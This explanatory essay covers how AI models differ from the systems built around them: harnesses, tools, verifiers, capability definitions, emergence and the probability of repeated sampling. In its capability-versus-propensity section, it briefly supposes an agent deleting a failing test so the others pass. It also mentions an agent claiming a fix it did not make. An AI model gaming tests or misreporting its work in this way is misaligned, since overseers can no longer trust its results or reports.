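# Model abilities and system-level capabilities: how they differ, and what can be tested before a system exists

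## What is a model, and what is the system built around it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network acts on another. Developers set the weights by training the network, which means running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting the weights where the output falls short. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. An AI system, which is what people actually use, consists of one or more models and the software, tools, memory and permissions through which they act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which over 100 experts contributed, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models of different sizes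 with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, a model is an essential component of a system but needs something further, such as a user interface, to become one. The exact boundary between the two is less settled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found roughly twice as many definitions of "AI system" and related terms as of "AI model". Many of the definitions of "AI model" explain it only by its relation to a system. Their paper, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction can affect who is held legally responsible. When a Chinese court convicted the developers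 of an application called AlienChat for producing obscene material, it held them at fault rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components of the system had drawn out the behaviour.

### One call to a model

Software uses a model by sending it a text, the prompt, and collecting the text that comes back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt first becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens one after another, and software turns them back into text. One such run is a call. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a call as a function from a context *c* to an output *y*, though the choice of each token usually involves some chance, so the same *c* can yield a different *y*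 each time. Many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer, which can also happen within a single call.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, counting both input and output. Any information the model uses in that call must be in its weights or in the context window.

A model retains nothing from one call to the next. A chat program appears to remember what its user typed ten minutes ago because the software around the model sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* tells programmers who build on its Claude models to do this. It adds that programmers can write Claude's earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from the invented history. Anthropic is also beta testing a service that stores the conversation in software outside the model,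 so that each request carries only the new messages.

### A bug, first with a bare model

Suppose a web program has several hundred files, and a faulty line in one of them lets people log in without entering a password. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses this kind of fault to show how one might test a coding agent.

With a bare model call, a programmer describes the login problem and asks for a fix. The model has only that description and its weights, which encode a good deal about how login code usually looks and goes wrong. It may name the likely cause and offer a plausible correction. But it has no access to the program's files, so the correction may rely on a function the program does not have. The model also cannot run the code or change it, so the fault remains until the programmer fixes it.

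The programmer can get better results by finding the right file and pasting it in, applying the suggested change, running the program's tests and pasting the error messages back. This often works, but the programmer is then doing by hand most of what software does in a full system.

### The same bug with a system

That software is the harness. It builds the model's inputs, keeps its memory, runs its tools and determines when to stop. Many authors call it a scaffold, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reserves "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and modules added to it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its purpose, which follows directly from how a call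 works: to give the model, at each step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

A tool is an operation that the harness can carry out at the model's request, such as searching files or running a command. The prompt lists the available tools. The model produces only text, which is either a final answer or a request, in a set format, that names a tool and its arguments. If it is a request, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle is the agent loop, and a system that runs one is an agent.

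For the login fault, the first request might be a search for the word "password" across all the files. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a typical sequence for fixing a bug: the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes an error that an automatic style checker flagged, and runs the tests once more. The search and reading tools supply the facts that the bare call lacked, the editing tool makes the change, and the loop lets each result shape the next step. Searching may well be the most valuable part. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, cites earlier work in which locating the bug was the main bottleneck. Every agent in the study that let the model choose its actions had tools for reading, searching, editing and executing code.

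Stored notes help because the prompt grows with every step of the loop, and Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Harnesses therefore compact the history, replacing it with a shorter version. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after each tool result whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold, and compacts it if so. Compaction loses some detail, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Anthropic therefore keeps a complete log outside the context window, from which the harness can fetch earlier events. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can also request that the harness write, read or delete files that persist across sessions. For example, if a note records that the login tests need a particular database running, the model won't have to rediscover this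 in the next session.

A planner can be simple. In Codex, it is another tool, which takes a written plan and an explanation. For the login fault, the plan might be to reproduce the problem, find the password check, correct it, add a test for the empty case and run all the tests. The model that carries out the plan also wrote it, so the plan contains no new information. But later calls have it in their context, which makes them less likely to stray from the task. Other harnesses make planning a separate phase before any action.

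A checker, or verifier, is anything that distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones, such as a test, a program, another model or a person. For this bug, the obvious verifier is a test that submits an empty password and checks that the program rejects it. A change that locked out every user would also pass that test, so the harness runs the program's other tests as well. When a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the next prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides model and harness more sharply, leaving all reasoning to the model and describing a harness that never second-guesses its outputs. A harness that doesn't finish until the tests pass doesn't match that description. Reid and colleagues think agents do better at software than at, for instance, law because software is easier to check, while verifying legal work takes a qualified practitioner.

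Finally, a harness can run several agents. One might look for the fault, a second write the correction and a third review it, all using the same model with different instructions. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* gives the model tools to start, list, wait for and stop sub-agents. The technology site VentureBeat reported that, for long projects, Anthropic has used an initializer agent to set up the environment and a coding agent that then works in it.

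Permissions determine which requests the harness will carry out. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but this restriction does not apply to external tools that a user adds. Two installations of the same product can therefore differ in what they can do.

A harness doesn't have to be elaborate. Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven harnesses and found that one, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines of code, with a single loop, a single tool and limits on cost and steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has 43 tools.

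### What a test score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. SWE-bench Verified, for years the usual benchmark for coding agents, consists of real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the ones that already worked, regardless of what the agent claims. Anthropic's evaluation guide separates the transcript, which records everything the agent produced, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may say it has fixed a login page that accepts empty passwords when the page still accepts them.

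Because outputs vary between runs, testers repeat each task, and the score depends heavily on how they combine the repeats. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, about 42%. The first figure is useful when one good answer is enough and someone can recognise it. The second is closer to what Reid and colleagues call reliability.

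An agent's score is always a score for the model and the harness together, as Anthropic says. Rombaut chose not to run benchmarks because the results would mix the effects of the harness with those of the model, the prompts and incidental settings such as cost caps. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), a post for Google's developers, describes development teams with the same problem, who see a composite score move by a few percentage points and don't know why.

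Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of, for example with better prompts, more computing power per answer, more attempts, or added memory and planning modules. A success under fair conditions shows that the model or system can do the task, but a failure is much harder to interpret. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many trials of a task, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken. One audit found tasks that required a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location.

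All of this concerns capability, which is what a model or system can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. For example, an agent with permission to edit the login code can usually edit the tests too, so it could delete a failing test to make the remaining ones pass. Capability covers whether the agent can do this, and propensity covers how often it does so unasked, which may change with the instructions, the tools and the situation. Some safety tests put questions to a bare model and infer from the answers how an agent built on it would behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody has justified this inference, since the bare model and the agent differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

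### Tests now, systems later

Bengio and colleagues describe AI development as a series of stages, sometimes carried out by different developers. For example, one company might train a model and another might build a customer-service chatbot on top of it. The parts are also increasingly interchangeable. Codex can send its requests to any service that follows the same protocol, and OpenHands, an open-source harness, can run the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A developer who tests a model before release can therefore test it alone or in harnesses that already exist, but not in the ones customers will write later.

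A harness can lose value as models change. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so its engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model they tried, didn't do this, and the resets were no longer needed. The company has since split its hosted agents into a log, a harness and a sandbox, so that it can replace each one separately. It borrowed this aim from the designers of early operating systems, who had to provide for "programs as yet unthought of".

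An engineer can meet that aim by keeping the interfaces general, but someone judging whether a model is safe to release needs to know what those programs, which no one has thought of yet, will be able to do with it. Today's tests can overstate or understate this. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment often overstate how useful a system is in practice. A test of the bare model can instead understate what it could do with tools. A model that cannot locate the login fault from a description alone may locate it in seconds once someone else's harness gives it a search tool.

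## When does a capability belong to the system rather than the model?

A model may miss a login fault when given only a description but find it when given a search tool. A tester could report that the model was always able to find such faults and only lacked access to the files, or that the model and the tool together have a capability that the model lacks. Both reports fit the test results, and choosing between them requires a more precise definition of "can" than most test reports give.

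### What "can" leaves out

The claim "X has the capability to do T" is an abbreviation. In full, it says that X, given resources R (time, computing power, length of output), tools U and k attempts, succeeds on tasks of type T with a probability of at least τ:

P(X succeeds on a task of type T | R, U, k) ≥ τ

Someone also has to decide which tasks belong to T, what counts as success and, if the system makes several attempts, who picks the good one. Suppose an agent with a search tool fixes 60% of login faults within an hour. It has the capability if τ is 0.5 but not if τ is 0.9. If the time limit were one minute, it might not have the capability even at 0.5.

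*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present if the average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and small changes of wording make no difference. The formula has no separate term for tools or repeated attempts, so a tester has to state those as well. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also defines capability as a stable pattern, in this case over groups of similar test items, so a tester can learn little from a single failure.

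### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from what they take to be the working assumption among engineers, that a model can do a task if it reliably does the task under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the procedure for choosing tokens and any other software around the model. The assumption explains why a bad prompt doesn't take a capability away, just as Kevin, in their example, can tell Ming vases from forgeries even though he gets some wrong in a badly lit room.

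Kevin might also get every vase right because he has already seen them all with their labels. Models can succeed by accident in the same way. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition. This happened with BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that the scores were largely explained by simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on items they wrote so that the shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

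Harding and Sharadin therefore make the analysis conditional. A model can do T if, under some background conditions, it reliably does T when it is "trying" to. They say a model is trying to do T when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing T, but they don't claim that models have intentions. To check whether a model is trying, the tester changes the input in ways that should change the answer and in ways that shouldn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". The tester discards the outputs that fail this check and measures how often the rest are correct.

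Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there is little left to hold steady. Behaviour alone never fully settles which explanation is best, and they expect that researchers will sometimes have to look inside the model. But the conditional form does explain why training a chatbot on human preferences makes it much less likely to produce hate speech, yet the right prompt can often still get it to do so. On their account, the training mostly changes how often the model tries, which is a matter of propensity, and leaves the capability in place.

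### Competence and performance

Linguistics has an older version of this distinction. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes as a speaker's idealized knowledge of a grammar and the constrained use of that knowledge in actual speech. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the terms without the word "knowledge". Competence is the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely behaviour meets that standard in a given experiment. Performance can exceed competence, as when a student cheats, or fall short of it, as when a student knows the material but is nervous.

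They argue that researchers use the distinction to question language models' successes but not their failures. In one of their examples, Hu and Frank tested whether models track grammar. Asking a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", often gave worse results than checking which one the model rated as more probable. The question also requires the model to judge sentences explicitly, which has nothing to do with following the grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes on similar grounds that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance in how it answers prompts. This works for grammar, where there are two sentences to compare. It is hard to see how it would work for fixing a login fault, which takes a long series of actions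 and has no single right string.

"Ideal conditions" also need a limit. With unlimited paper and patience, a clerk who can follow written instructions could carry out any computation that can be written as rules. If ideal conditions include that much, the clerk is competent at nearly everything, and "competent" no longer distinguishes one clerk from another.

### Multiplication on paper, and with a calculator

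Suppose a model fails to multiply two six-digit numbers when it may output only the answer, but succeeds when it may write out the steps. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who can't solve a problem mentally but can with pen and paper. They cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that each token it writes extends what it can compute. More passes can help even if the model writes nothing. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that refines its internal state repeatedly before answering. On one sentence-completion problem, it favoured the wrong word after a few repetitions and the right one after more.

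Both accounts imply that the model can multiply. That seems right if the claim includes the token allowance, since the weights produce every partial product and the scratch paper only stores them. The model can multiply six-digit numbers in 2,000 tokens, but not in one pass. But if the working outgrows the context window, a harness has to save it between calls. No single call then completes the job, so multiplication at that length is a capability of the model and the harness together.

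Suppose a word problem about lorries and crates requires a large multiplication. The model gets the arithmetic wrong, and a calculator can't read the problem. Together they solve it, so the capability belongs to the system. If the task is only to multiply two numbers that someone has already typed in, the calculator can do it without the model.

Whether a tool helps a model show an ability or supplies the ability itself depends on what the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over puzzles in which the model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that language models did about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires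 counting positions, which models at the time did badly unless they could run Python code. Running code removes an obstacle if the test is meant to measure analogy, but it supplies the tested ability if the test is meant to measure counting.

Harding and Sharadin's test for trying doesn't show whether the model or an attached calculator did the multiplication. The two together pass because the answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when the wording changes. Harding and Sharadin also count the surrounding software among the background conditions, so a model that succeeds under "some set of conditions" could be credited with whatever its best tool does. A better check is to interfere with the tool. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, measures performance on a task with no help, with correct answers to the prerequisite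 steps, and with false ones. A tester could similarly rig the calculator to return wrong products. If the final answer follows the wrong product, the calculator did the multiplication. If the model rejects an impossible product, it can do at least some arithmetic itself.

### One correct answer in a thousand

Producing a correct answer once in a thousand samples may not be enough to count as a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could give any answer a language model could, but they think it has almost no abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also avoids counting rare successes as ability, by using two thresholds in its definitions. Tasks with a success rate near zero are out of the model's reach, tasks above a much higher threshold are within it, and those in between form a frontier where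 results vary a lot.

The success rate expected from chance also matters. If the answer is a three-digit code, guessing also succeeds once in a thousand tries. If it is a twenty-line correction to a program, random tokens would almost never produce it, so a single success suggests that the weights contain something relevant, though possibly only a memorised copy.

A verifier can make a system reliable at a task that the model rarely solves in one attempt. If each attempt independently has a 0.001 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A harness that samples 3,000 times and can recognise the right answer will usually deliver it, so at τ = 0.9 the capability belongs to the model, the sampling loop and the verifier together. But an average success rate of one in a thousand can also mean that the model always solves one task in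 a thousand and never solves the rest. More attempts don't help in that case, so a tester has to report the success rate for each task separately.

For some purposes, one success is enough. Harding and Sharadin note that with harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may care whether there is any situation in which the model does it.

### Abilities that appear after fine-tuning

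Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples chosen for a purpose. Because it changes the weights, Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training a new model that starts from the old one's weights, so an ability that appears after fine-tuning strictly belongs to the new model. But if the fine-tuning took very little computing power, they count that as indirect evidence that the old model had the ability too. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computing power needed. *The Master Key Hypothesis* makes a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which need training.

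There is some evidence that training can uncover abilities as well as create them. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuned versions did better on language tasks but scored almost the same on the paper's measure of underlying language competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic. The networks had already formed a general method, but memorised answers interfered with it until further training removed them.

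Fine-tuning doesn't provide a cut-off, because enough of it can create an ability the model didn't have. Treating fine-tuning as a resource and stating how much of it the claim allows is more useful. The claim is then often about what a person can do with the model. Harding and Sharadin point out that "inexperienced programmers can create malware using this model" may be true even if "this model can create malware" is false.

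Fine-tuning can also create a problem for Harding and Sharadin's own analysis. Suppose it worked so well that no prompt ever produced hate speech again. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin reply that the analysis can also require the model to have a "practically available" way of doing the task, meaning an action that would accomplish it and that the model has a real probability of taking. This solves the problem but makes capability depend partly on propensity, which the analysis had kept separate.

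### Primitive at which level?

To say that a system can do something its parts can't, someone must first decide what the parts are. An engineer who builds a coding agent treats "multiply two numbers" as a primitive ability, one that other abilities build on. Someone who studies arithmetic in language models breaks multiplication down into single-digit products, carrying and keeping columns aligned. Each of those consists of operations on lists of numbers inside the network, where nothing obviously corresponds to a digit.

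*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, borrows an example from Michael Polanyi, who pointed out that literature is built from language. Grammar governs how words form sentences, but the concept of a romantic novel has no meaning at the level of words, and critics discuss novels without discussing the alphabet. Each level has its own objects and rules, and much of what happens there can be understood without the level below.

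An ability therefore counts as primitive when the description we are using doesn't break it down further. If we treat individual artificial neurons as the parts, then trivially no part has any of a language model's abilities, whereas if we treat the whole product as the only part, that part has every ability the system has. For questions about AI systems, it is usually most useful to treat the components engineers can swap as the parts: the model, each tool, the memory and the verifier.

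### Five things "emergent" can mean

In AI's best-known definition of emergence, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that it therefore can't be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a much-cited example, in which models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. Researchers still dispute whether such jumps reflect the models or the way they are scored. This kind of emergence concerns the scale of the model, not its tools or harness, and forecasts of what a larger model will do depend on it.

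Physicists have an older use for the word "emergence". In "More is Different" (1972), Philip Anderson argued that large collections of parts have properties that the parts don't. McKenzie defines emergence by this novelty. The shininess of a piece of gold is emergent because a single gold atom isn't shiny, but the mass of the piece isn't emergent because it is essentially the sum of the masses of its atoms. He distinguishes novelty from sudden change. Water's density jumps when it boils, but he sees no difference in kind between liquid and gas, and some materials acquire new properties without a jump.

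Emergence by composition is novelty of this sort, with the model held fixed. Claiming that a model with tools, or a group of agents, can do something that none of its parts can do requires this kind of emergence. An agent with six tools has far fewer parts than a piece of gold, but McKenzie's definition also covers processes that repeat simple steps many times, as an agent loop does. Emergence isn't needed to claim that one harness scores higher than another with the same model, or that tests of the parts don't add up to the performance of the whole. The latter claim requires only an interaction effect.

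"Emergent" sometimes means surprising. Krakauer and colleagues found papers that apply the word to any ability that developers did not explicitly train into a model. Surprise depends on the observer and wears off, while an emergent property such as the shine of gold remains after someone explains it. Surprise matters for safety planning because people rarely prepare for what they don't expect, but it isn't evidence about how a system works.

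Krakauer and colleagues ask for more than any of these. They would reserve the word for cases in which a system's new organisation allows a new, shorter description that still predicts what the system does. Their main example is fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. For a language model, this would mean finding a compact structure inside the network that explains the new ability. One candidate is a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal picture of the board, although another study described that picture as a large collection of rules of thumb.

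By this standard, a sudden improvement is weak evidence of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program may work only once someone adds its last control loop, and that this shouldn't be called emergence. Similarly, an agent may start passing its tests only when an engineer connects the final tool. The agent then has a new system-level capability, but its engineers can explain it from the list of parts.

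Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues instead that language models have genuinely emergent abilities, because abilities such as recognising a cat are spread across the network's weights and belong to no single neuron or layer. That is a good argument that the abilities are novel relative to individual neurons. It doesn't supply the shorter description that Krakauer and colleagues want, and they could accept most of it without calling the abilities emergent.

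### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong emergence, which bears more directly on testing. Mark Bedau (1997) calls a property of a whole weakly emergent if we can derive it from the parts, their rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the process step by step. David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from the lower level but cannot be deduced from the facts there, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case. His definition of weak emergence is looser than Bedau's and covers whatever is unexpected given the lower-level rules.

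Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which McKenzie describes, shows why weak emergence still allows prediction. Red and blue residents live on a grid, and each moves to an empty square if too few neighbours share their colour. Even when residents want only about 30% of their neighbours to be like them, the grid separates into large red and blue blocks. Few people would guess this from the rule, but running the model shows it, because the rule and the starting positions determine the outcome.

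An AI system's outputs follow from its weights, code, inputs and the random numbers it draws, and they can be derived by running it. There is therefore no reason to expect anything stronger than weak emergence in what it does. Early testing relies on this, because someone who has the parts, or good enough stand-ins for them, can learn what the whole will do by assembling and running it. If the emergence were strong, even complete knowledge of the parts wouldn't be enough to predict the whole.

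In practice, simulation requires the actual parts, and a model's weights don't exist before training. Training can also be extremely sensitive to small changes. Havlík cites a study in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ altered the result as much as starting from new random weights. A trial run can still show what such training usually produces, but not exactly which network will result. Nor can a simulation fully reproduce outside conditions such as users and websites.

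### Is the line between model and system arbitrary?

One might object that all this depends on a boundary that people draw for convenience. The bare network can't produce even a sentence without software that turns text into tokens and picks each new token using the network's scores. Commercial products add filters and hidden instructions that outsiders may not be able to remove. Whoever decides which of these parts count as the model seems also to decide which capabilities belong to it.

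Harding and Sharadin draw the line where Sun and colleagues do, around the parameters and architecture, but they call the choice mostly a convention. They treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed across all evaluations. If the surrounding software became complex enough, they would regard the combination as a new model.

Despite this objection, a convention does no harm if the tester states it. The claim "With these weights fixed, success on these tasks rises from 20% to 70% when we add a search tool" is true or false whatever anyone calls the model, so testers who disagree about the word "model" can still check each other's figures. Saying that a capability belongs to the system is a claim of this type. It means that the whole system reaches the required success rate and that no listed part reaches it alone on the same tasks with the same resources and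 attempts.

Something held fixed in every test may still change afterwards. Harding and Sharadin consider a filter that perfectly blocks a harmful output. They say the model keeps its general ability and lacks it only when deployed with the filter. But if every evaluation included that filter, their own rule would make the filter part of the model, and the ability would go unrecorded. Anyone who later obtained the weights could run them without the filter. For safety tests, it therefore seems better to hold fixed only what a future user could not change.

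## How can a system do what its model cannot do alone?

A harness can give a system capabilities that none of its parts has, without changing the model's weights. It can do this by storing text that doesn't fit in the context window, sampling many answers, catching mistakes before later steps build on them, or running tools. Basic probability is enough to calculate how much most of these methods help and where they stop working.

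### Memory outside the context window

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves how much a harness can add by keeping part of the working outside the context window. The system is one model inside a very simple harness. When the model writes a "call", the harness sets the current text aside and starts a fresh context that contains only a subproblem. When the model writes a "return", the harness deletes the working for that subproblem and adds the answer to the text it had set aside. The model can also make calls while working on a subproblem, so the set-aside texts form a stack. The stack can grow very large, but the model processes only the text on top.

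Let S be the most text that any one context may hold, and assume S is at least the length of the input. The main theorem is that such a system, with contexts of size proportional to S, can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. A model alone, with a context of that size, can solve only problems that take up to roughly S² steps.

The saving is so large because even large numbers take few digits to write. The model can follow a computation of T steps by breaking it into questions about what a given memory cell held after a given step. Each answer depends on what that cell and its neighbours held one step earlier, so each question leads to a few more of the same type, until they reach the starting state. A question needs only the input and two numbers, one for the step and one for the cell, and 20 binary digits are enough to write any number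 up to a million.

Compaction gains less than deep recursion. Yang and colleagues show that a harness that keeps its work in a single running text can solve only problems that need memory at most proportional to S, however cleverly it shortens that text. Recursion to a fixed number of levels does no better. If S grows as a polynomial in n, the bare model can solve only problems in the class P, a single text with summaries reaches PSPACE, and deep recursion reaches EXPTIME. Computer scientists widely believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. A more elaborate harness, with several models and its own rules for when to call them, can't solve more than call and return can, provided that its tools don't exceed the same limits on computation.

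The proof concerns an idealised transformer of fixed size, with a simplified form of attention and numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of S. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also assumes that every call gives the right answer. The recursion may have to go exponentially deep, and a harness that doesn't store earlier answers may recompute them repeatedly. The input also has to fit in the context window, so if a problem depends on a fact in a document that is too long, recursion doesn't help until something else retrieves that fact.

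An experiment on a 4×4 Go board gives some idea of how much of this holds for trained networks. Yang and colleagues trained three small networks of the same design to reproduce an exact solver's search for a forced win. The first wrote out the whole search in a single context, the second could erase working and keep summaries, and the third, the recursive network, used call and return. On positions like those in training, the recursive network reproduced the full search 91.8% of the time, against 73.4% for the first network and 71.0% for the second. On searches longer than those in training, it did so 38.5% of the time, against 1.0% for the first and 5.6% for the second. The recursive network never needed more than 54 tokens of context at once, while the first needed up to 16,356.

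These differences are large, but each network was trained separately, so the experiment doesn't compare one fixed model with and without a harness. The problem is worse in the other experiment, on logic puzzles, where the recursive model was fine-tuned and the models it was compared with were only prompted. The recursive Go network also still made an error somewhere in most of the longer searches, so a theorem about error-free calls doesn't apply to them.

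### Many attempts and a verifier

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.02 on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Researchers call this figure coverage. It is the success rate of a system that can always recognise the right answer.

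Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a model gets 2% of its attempts right, and a verifier passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier accepts on average 2 right answers and 4.9 of the 98 wrong ones, so only about 29% of the accepted answers are right.

Further sampling can't improve on this, because it adds right and wrong answers to the accepted pile in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. A harness that makes N attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones returns a right answer with probability

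(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor, a/s, is the upper limit on the system's success rate. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N attempts, which approaches 1 as N grows. In the example, a = 0.02 and s = 0.069, so the system succeeds 15% of the time with ten attempts, 29% with a hundred and still 29% with a million. To raise the limit to 90%, the verifier would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 440.

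*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) therefore separates proof checkers from verifiers such as unit tests. A proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so a = s and more attempts can only help. If it rejects some correct proofs, the harness just has to sample for longer. Unit tests check a program on a limited set of inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all.

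Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 solutions per problem from each of several models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the solutions that passed. Weaker models' passing solutions failed the hidden tests more often. For some of these models, even an unlimited number of attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's first attempts were correct more often than their passing solutions were. When the researchers also counted a penalty for each wrong program returned, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model with a high penalty.

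Iyengar repeated part of this work and found that the tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. This doesn't contradict the earlier work, because GPT-4o also writes far fewer wrong programs, so its programs that pass are still more likely to be right. But the gap between the two rates means that a verifier's error rate with today's model doesn't carry over to the next one. Iyengar recommends measuring it again whenever the model changes, which nobody can do for a model that doesn't exist yet.

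Rejecting correct answers also hurts performance when a system makes few attempts. In Iyengar's data on coding agents, with a single attempt per problem, adding a model to judge each solution lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct solutions and the system had no second attempt to replace them.

The coverage formula also assumes that p is the same for every attempt, so using an average over easy and hard problems can overstate coverage. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 4% of the time and the other half never. Its average is 2%, as before, but a hundred attempts per problem now give 49% coverage instead of 87%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper limit on coverage, which is reached only if all problems are equally hard.

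Problems in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves an average problem from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but Iyengar calculates 61% from the model's success rate on each problem. On 44 of the 128 problems, the model almost never succeeds. This variation also explains why, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports, coverage over a whole benchmark rises slowly, roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that problems with success rates close to zero slow the rise in average coverage.

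### Long chains of steps

Many tasks need a series of steps that all have to go right. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n succeed with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps:

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

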